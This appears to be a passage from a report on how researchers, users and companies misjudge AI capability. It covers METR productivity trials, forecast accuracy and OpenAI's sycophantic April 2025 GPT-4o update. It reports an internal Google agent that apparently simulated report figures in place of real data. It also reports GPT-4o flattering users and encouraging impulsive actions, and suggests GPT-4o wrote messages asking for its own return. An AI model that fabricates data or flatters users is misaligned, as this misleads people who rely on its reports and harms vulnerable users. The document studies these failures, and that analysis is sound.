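The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which the researchers could calculate one. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About one paper in six had tested the best model available. The gap widened by about four points with each year of publication. The median by field ranged from about 3 points in scientific reasoning to 12.6 in education.

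The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could analyse included a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay would make the median gap 14.84 points, and assuming a year's delay would make it 3.83. In the 746 papers that included a usable date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52. Researchers who record the date may be more careful about choosing models, so the figure for the whole literature could be higher than 3.52, but 10.45 may well be too high.

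Some papers also name their models too vaguely to identify the version. The audit classed the best model tested as GPT-3.5 or older in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, but only 174 of those 810 explicitly named such a model. Most of the others just said "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5 by default. When the researchers instead guessed the version from the date and other details, the overall median gap fell only slightly, to 9.01 points.

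Papers also reveal little about elicitation. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Only 21.2% of the full texts that tested such a model stated whether the mode was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, such as web search, 5.6% stated whether the model had access to any. Readers of the other papers cannot tell whether the researchers used weak settings.

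Gringras and Salahshoor use SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to illustrate how much settings could matter. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and apply nine downgrades, such as removing tools, to reach 9.9%. This is only a sketch, because they took just three of the nine steps from direct measurements on the test, and each of those three also involved a change of model. Still, if nine independent handicaps each left a model with 90% of its ability, the model would show only 39% of what it could do.

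Despite these gaps, about 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions about AI or language models in general. The researchers estimated this share by correcting the automatic classification against 231 papers they had coded themselves. A doctor who reads that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" may be learning about a small, cheap model tested a year earlier with its reasoning mode off. Of the papers expected to include a comparison with people, 8.9% had all three problems by a strict definition: they tested a model far behind the best one, left out important settings, and made general claims about AI without that comparison.

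Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that testing older models led to more negative conclusions. The models in papers with negative conclusions were no further behind the best models than those in papers with positive ones (difference −0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). The researchers did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change.

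Readers can still end up too pessimistic, because negative results go out of date faster. Stronger models will usually pass a test that GPT-4 passed in 2024, but a GPT-4 failure is much weaker evidence of how its successors will do. A regulator who gives old successes and old failures equal weight will tend to underestimate current models. As a partial remedy, Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that authors state the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and what kind of AI their claim is meant to cover. They estimate that this would take about two sentences.

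### Where intensive users go wrong

Even the people who use a model most can misjudge it. They work with it every day and can come to notice mainly its faults, as OpenAI's staff did with GPT-3.5 in 2022.

In May 2026, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was saying that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, employees were mocking the same technology on an internal message board. In one joke described by 404 Media, an employee had asked Jetski, Google's internal coding agent, where the figures in a report came from, and it replied that a helper agent had simulated them instead of taking them from live systems. The post got more than 400 upvotes, and one employee estimated that colleagues had shared hundreds or even thousands of jokes about AI over the past year. The failure is serious, since someone could have based a decision on invented figures. Such posts are a good source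 of examples of what can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because people share the failures that are funny or infuriating and hardly anyone posts a joke about a bug that an agent fixed correctly.

Other intensive users dwell on their best results. In March 2026 Karpathy said on a podcast that he had hardly typed a line of code since December. Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, reports that Karpathy had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to delegating 80% of it to an agent. Another agent ran the lights, heating and security in his house. He said he was in a "state of psychosis" over what might be possible, and felt nervous when he saw people online doing things he had not tried. Someone like this is looking for the limits of the technology and will naturally remember the attempts that reached them. Karpathy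 also knows which jobs suit an agent and how to rescue one that goes wrong, so his results partly reflect his own skill.

How much this bias matters depends on what one wants to know. A single properly checked success can show that a model can do a task, while a failure may only reflect a poor setup. An intensive user's best results are therefore valuable in a release review, particularly for judging dangerous abilities. They are much less useful for predicting how a model will perform for an ordinary customer, which requires counting the failures as well. Any claim about productivity needs measurement.

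Engineers on the same team can agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether to use it. Charity Majors, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that both sides have a point. Enthusiasts are right that some teams have made sudden leaps in what they can achieve with AI, and sceptics are right that a team which releases code faster than its engineers can read it will lose reliability and end up with systems nobody understands. Majors sees no natural feedback loop between the two groups. One of the Google employees who spoke to 404 Media said that AI had relieved the bottleneck in writing code, but that testing and human review were now holding everything up. An enthusiast who counts the code written and a sceptic who counts the hours spent reviewing it could both be right, but neither would be measuring the value of the finished product.

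Experience also goes out of date. An engineer who has worked with a model for months has learned which tasks not to give it, and may keep avoiding them after a better model arrives. Despite using AI heavily, this engineer has used the new model very little. METR has questioned company employees' judgements of a model because they, too, had spent little time with it before assessing it.

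## Productivity and progress: estimates compared with measurements

Programmers who use AI all day have a strong sense of how much time it saves them, but they can rarely check it, because they do each task only once, with AI or without it, and have to guess how long the other way would have taken. When METR compared such guesses with recorded times in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster, although it had made them slower. By contrast, forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

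### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the trial. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code.

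Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Developers could use any AI tool on 136 of the 246 tasks, or none if they didn't expect it to help, and had to work without generative AI on the other 110. Their main AI tool was Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models at the time.

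It matters that the developers defined their tasks before the coin flip. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, and AI can raise both without getting more done, for instance by writing longer code that does the same job. METR instead compared how long the tasks took:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A value of −50% would mean that AI halved the time. The result was +19%, so tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval +2% to +39%). The unadjusted averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

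Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. The economists expected a cut of 39%, and the machine learning experts expected 38%. Both groups' predictions were less accurate than the developers', even though METR had described the trial to them in detail and offered them money for accuracy.

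The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, but they believed AI sped them up when it slowed them down. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues looked into 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, it lacked long-standing contributors' unwritten knowledge, and the developers were too optimistic about how much it would help. They were free to ignore the AI,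 and presumably would have done so more often had they known it was slowing them down.

It is less clear why the developers did not notice the slowdown. Some told METR that working with AI took less effort, so they may have assumed it also took less time, but the trial did not establish this.

Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had slowed down by a similar amount, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The small number of developers and the unusual setting are bigger weaknesses. Becker and colleagues note that AI might well speed up people who are starting a small project or working in code they don't know. They also expected better models to change the result, so the 19% slowdown applies to tools from February to June 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones.

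### A follow-up that lost its keenest users

METR began a second trial in August 2025. By the time METR (2026) reported on it in February, 57 developers had worked on more than 800 tasks. For the 10 who had returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change, so neither result alone shows that AI helped.

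METR calls these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Many developers took up agents such as Claude Code and Codex during 2025, and more of them refused to do half their work without AI. One participant compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. The people who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to stay out of the study. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

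Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined the study told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves five minutes on seven of them and 50 minutes on the other three. Over all ten tasks, AI saves 185 minutes out of 1,000, or 18.5%. If the developer submits only those seven to a trial, the measured saving will be 5%.

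METR also found problems it considered less severe. Some developers left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and could not easily say how long either job had taken.

The argument that the estimate is too low assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up most, and the first trial gives reason to be cautious about that assumption. A developer who holds back a task because they are sure AI would halve the time could be wrong. Still, it would be hard to mistake a two-hour job for a 20-hour one, and METR's conversations with participants also suggested that AI was helping them more than it had a year earlier. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that the estimate is too low, though nobody can tell from these data by how much.

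### Speed and value

Even a perfect measurement of time would not show how much more a person achieves. In May, METR (2026) illustrated the difference with an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code changes. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five, so the engineer produces four documents and 0.8 of a code change per day. If AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour but doesn't speed up documents, the engineer produces four of each.

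The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, so the engineer is 1.67 times as fast on the old tasks. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer is three times as fast on the new tasks. The gain in value lies between these figures. Suppose that the engineer needs both kinds of work, and that the value of a day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. The value then rises from 1.79 to 4, so an engineer who truthfully claims to work three times as fast produces only 2.24 times as much value.

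METR shows that the increase in value will be between the two measures of speedup if people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI speeds up each task. The second condition may not hold for people who misjudge how AI affects their speed, as the developers did in 2025.

The gap is widest when AI lets someone do a large job with almost no effort. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs and that would have taken far longer by hand. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it easy.

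This also complicates estimates for whole economies. Tamkin and McCrory calculated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot raised productivity by about 17%. They reasoned that people regularly used it for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and finished those tasks in a fifth of the time. METR thinks the figure is probably too high. Asking Claude may well let someone translate a paragraph five times as fast without speeding up everything a translator does by that much.

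### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was that AI made them three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, one of which was to have respondents estimate how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

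The respondents may have overestimated even the value. Only about 2% of those METR emailed replied, and people with a strong interest in AI were probably more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gain. It was suspicious of the claims of two others. A fifth seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in quantity more than in value. It could not judge the last two.

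METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR offers four explanations:

- Staff know about the 2025 trial and have corrected their estimates towards the truth.
- They know about the trial and have corrected too far.
- Their tasks differ from other people's.
- They are less able to move their time to the tasks where AI would add the most value.

METR leans weakly towards the first. The survey cannot distinguish a good correction from an excessive one, because both would produce low answers. METR would need to know how much its staff had really gained.

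In an earlier study, Amy Deng of METR partly measured this using 5,305 transcripts of work that seven technical staff had done with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model read each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. Deng divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent, counting every ten-minute block in which they had typed at least one message. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. Deng also asked several of the staff how much faster they had been over a few days, and they all gave lower figures than those calculated from the transcripts.

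The transcript figures are probably too high, so they are not clear evidence that METR's staff correct too far. The language model estimated a longer time than people did in most of the 34 cases that Deng used to check it. Time that someone spent reading an agent's code without typing could go uncounted. Cadillac tasks also raised the figures. In a sample of eight code changes by one staff member, 3.5 were work they would not have done without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated time.

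Deng therefore treats the figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain. They also cover only the part of the day that people spend with Claude Code. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings finishes in eight hours what would once have taken 20, an overall gain of 2.5 times.

The person who saved the most time usually ran more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Deng suggests that METR's first trial, which assigned tasks one at a time, could have missed such gains. But an engineer who starts a third agent because it takes no extra effort may give it unimportant work, so running more agents could also widen the gap between how much faster engineers work and how much more value they produce.

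### Newer measurements

If good developers will no longer work without AI, researchers can compare one model with another instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this design, in which METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

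Everyone had the same task, so nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI. However, the 1.8 covers only the speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled people's speed, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI, but the pilot did not measure how much Opus 4.6 had sped them up. It also used a single task with a clear numerical goal, the kind of work where AI tends to do best.

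In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied company records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both simple assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the firms' output did not rise to match. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Google employees had described the same problem when they complained about review in 2026.

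Developers who estimate their own gain can easily miss the time spent checking AI output, because much of that work falls on colleagues. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study from November, includes a survey in which the question about hours saved covered only the respondent's own tools and left out time spent on material colleagues had produced with AI. If an engineer saves nine hours but creates five hours of extra checking for teammates, the engineer will report nine hours saved when the team has gained four.

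People can also like a tool that saves them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The survey found that 86% were satisfied with it, although about 60% said it had saved them less than an hour. A company that judged Copilot by its popularity would have overestimated its usefulness.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done. The argument assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Even if Kwa is right, research output could have risen much less than code output.

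### Forecasts of progress

Dated forecasts can eventually be checked, whereas nobody can redo last month's work without AI to see how much it helped. The research group Epoch AI, with two partner organisations, scored 421 people's forecasts of what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and as a group they expected rapid change. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

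| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
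| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well, except on hacking, but were poor at predicting effects outside the laboratory. They expected about half the revenue the companies reached and three times as much public concern as there was.

They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during the year, which it did. This does not prove that 30% was a bad estimate, since things with a 30% chance happen quite often. Many explained that they did not expect models to give novices meaningful help in creating such a threat. Some also thought OpenAI would avoid reporting a higher risk, so part of the error was in predicting the company's behaviour rather than the model's capability.

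*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares several groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months generally took six to 18 months.

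Todd, who writes about AI and argued in early 2025 that human-level AI could arrive by 2030, was also too cautious. In August 2025 he forecast that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most people on the same forecasting panel expected. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected 60% or more on the hard problems by 2030.

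Estimates were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

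Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, including his own, but an older, more formal exercise had a similar outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament that included three language model benchmarks. Subject experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that models achieved, compared with 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% from superforecasters.

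The misses are not independent, so their number makes the case look stronger than it is. Progress sped up in 2024, and anyone who expected it to slow down again would have been wrong about nearly every benchmark at once. Todd says that his early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also made the mistake of expecting percentage scores to keep rising by the same number of points. If scores on a test have doubled from 2% to 4%, steady progress could later take them from 10% to 20%, whereas adding another two points would give a forecast of 12%.

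Some people did expect faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described an exceptionally fast rise in AI's abilities. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the forecast pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. They had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research at the start of 2025. However, OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than they had predicted.

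### How the two errors fit together

A person can overestimate how much time AI saves today and still underestimate how good it will be next year. An inflated estimate of today's gain can also hide progress. Suppose a developer believed in early 2025 that AI had cut a 100-minute task to 80 minutes, when the task actually took 119 minutes with AI. A year later, the developer times a similar task with a stopwatch, and it takes 82 minutes, as METR's uncertain estimate for returning developers suggests. AI will seem to have become slightly worse, although the time has fallen by 37 minutes, or almost a third.

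The two estimates also go wrong for different reasons. When people judge their own productivity gain, they remember how quickly the AI wrote code and tend to forget the time spent checking it, including time spent by other people. When they forecast progress, they start from the models they know and often expect recent growth to slow. More experience with a model does little to fix either problem. The developers in the first trial had just finished weeks of work with AI when they gave their wrong estimates.

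Most of the forecasts were also about capability, while the trials measured usefulness. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models in November on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that led its capabilities index. Models can therefore improve faster on benchmarks than almost anyone expected while users still overestimate how much finished work the models give them. Todd points out that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

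Revenue is harder to fit into this account, because it also grew faster than people expected and customers presumably pay for something they find useful. But what they are willing to pay depends on how useful they believe the product is. Many developers in the first trial, for example, kept using Cursor afterwards even though AI had slowed them down.

These studies affect how much weight a release review should give to what staff say, though none of them decided a launch. METR (2026) cited its earlier findings on poor calibration when it criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report. It recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased about the gain than the people doing the work.

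The 2025 trial is not a good reason for a company's reviewers to discount staff reports that a new model is much better than the last one. Reviewers may do so because they know that staff exaggerate their gains, but the trial tested whether people could compare working with AI to working without it, not whether they could compare two models. Reviewers who still cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI in general are making the mistake that Gringras and Salahshoor found in academic papers, and are likely to underestimate the model they are reviewing.

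## GPT-4o in 2025: testers' doubts and users' attachment

The disputes over GPT-4o were more about how the model behaved and affected people than about what it could do. They still matter for judging capability because, in its April 2025 release review, OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the doubts of a few people who had used the model. The company trusted the test results and regretted it within days. In August it misjudged its users again when it replaced GPT-4o and found that some of them were deeply attached to the old model.

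GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. The April 2025 update made the model markedly sycophantic (it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear). OpenAI first explained the mistake in a short apology, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and on 2 May gave far more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, called the first explanation "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a system outage.

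### What changed in training

OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, with several reward signals scoring each answer on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

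An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer that corrects a user's mistake scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user approval for the rest, the correction scores 7.4 and the flattery 6.6. If the main signal counts for 60%, the correction scores 6.8 and the flattery 7.2, so training will favour flattery even though nobody chose to reward it.

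User feedback may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at successive stages of training in several open models. On tests of social sycophancy, such as giving people too much validation, fine-tuning on example answers generally added more sycophancy than any other stage. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, which explained only why one version of GPT-4o was worse than the last.

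### Good results and a "slightly off" feeling

OpenAI tested the update's safety and used fixed tests to measure skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experts also talked to the model in what staff called a "vibe check". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and staff compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company had narrowed many candidates down to a handful. According to the article, the version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come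 back every day.

None of these tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users asking for harmful help. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the review. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to help judge it. A model trained to win approval will probably win more of it in a trial, whether or not its answers are better. Daily return visits measure popularity, and people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

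Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but accounts differ on how clear their warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

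Both versions could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. The difference matters because a reviewer who hears that a model flatters people can test for it, for example by asking the model to assess bad business plans, whereas a report that it feels slightly off leaves little to investigate.

OpenAI decided to launch because the users in the trial had responded well. A week later it called this "the wrong call".

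### Four days with the new version

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Altman announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and when one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

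By Sunday the company had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The public may have noticed what the A/B test missed because people could compare their conversations. A chatbot's compliment can seem sincere until hundreds of other people post the same one. An A/B test adds up users' reactions to individual answers, so it can show that users like compliments without showing that everyone is getting them.

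OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March, but this did not end the problem. Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases don't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, but HH alone can explain few of them, because it was available for only about four days.

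### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised several changes in its two accounts. Some are easy to check from outside, but the most important ones concern internal decisions.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before a launch | Kept: OpenAI published results for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Let users choose between personalities | Kept by late 2025 |
| Block launches over behaviour, even without numerical evidence | Unclear |
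| Give hands-on testing more weight | Unclear |
| Let volunteers try some models early, in an "alpha" phase | Unclear |
| Tell users about changes, including subtle ones | Mixed: OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning in August 2025 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the new test, which scores a model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy. OpenAI also used such scores as a reward in training. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

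This evidence has some of the weakness of the thumbs-up ratings, because OpenAI trained and tested the model on much the same measure. In an outside comparison of the two models, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

The August review of GPT-5 still had no good way to detect emotional dependency. OpenAI said in the system card that it was working on ways to measure this but had no reliable benchmark to share. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, an automated grader found that the August version of GPT-5, which had passed its release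 review, behaved as intended 50% of the time, and the October version 97%.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether testers' doubts now stop launches at OpenAI, since a company has little reason to announce a model it decided not to release. The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. One of the company's goals was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The kind of measure that had favoured HH in April still mattered a great deal, though this doesn't mean that anyone overruled a tester.

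### The removal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. TechBriefly (2025) reported that the company wanted to simplify the choice of models for its 700 million weekly users. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, OpenAI had assumed that almost everyone would be happy to get a better model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

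Many users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and some compared it to an "overworked secretary" (Fortune, 2025). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined why people objected, using 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from between 6 and 14 August. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence on the model, including one by a user who treated it as a partner in a creative business. About 27% expressed a personal attachment, and 6% expressed both. Lai also found that users who felt OpenAI had taken away their choice were more likely to describe the issue as a matter of rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they help to explain the protest but can't show how many users agreed with it.

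OpenAI's leaders were surprised. Altman wrote that they had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some things about GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways (quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). He told reporters that he had felt "not an ounce" of grief over its removal. In a post reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), a member of OpenAI's technical staff known as roon wrote that strange things were going on "on a scale I didn't appreciate" before the company tried to remove the model. Roon added that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return.

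Staff underestimated how people outside the company would feel about a model that staff considered outdated, as they had with ChatGPT's first launch in 2022. This time they misjudged how strongly a small group felt more than they misjudged the number of users.

In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, and the heaviest users' conversations had more emotional content. This gave OpenAI some warning, because it suggested that some people were becoming attached, but the research did not test how they would react if the model disappeared. A normal A/B test would not have shown this either, because it compares two models' answers, and users are not told that they are about to lose one of the models for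 good.

Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for subscribers paying $20 a month. Turley called its removal "a miss", and the company promised not to withdraw older models again without warning. It also said it would make GPT-5 warmer.

Altman said the most attached users were a very small percentage of the total. In October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of 800 million people. The company warned that such rare behaviour is hard to measure and that its estimate could change considerably.

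OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would again retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February, because later models had become warmer and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure covers all users, it understates demand among those who could still select the model. For example, if one user in 20 had access to it, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of that group. Users also had less reason to select it, because since September ChatGPT had been able to move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, whichever one they had picked. Some business customers kept GPT-4o inside their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

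Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the #keep4o hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, so the protest outlasted the first shock. Some OpenAI staff opposed the model just as firmly. In November 2025 roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. These critics saw danger in much of the same behaviour that users valued as warmth.

Developers still find it hard to remove sycophancy without losing warmth. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models from 2026, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to put accuracy first. The accuracy instructions cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of sycophantic failures from 27.4% to 3.1%, but raised its rate of overly cold replies from 0.9% to 15.5%. Coldness increased in all eight models, though not always by a statistically significant amount.

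### Reactions on Reddit

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examines whether the reaction to GPT-5 was unusual or whether users complain whenever a model changes. It draws on 668,063 Reddit posts from 20 communities devoted to AI products, covering October 2022 to December 2025. A language model identified which AI models each post mentioned and classed the poster's view as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers compared posts from before and after 35 releases. For OpenAI, they used the 46 days before and after each release and counted only posts that mentioned a single model.

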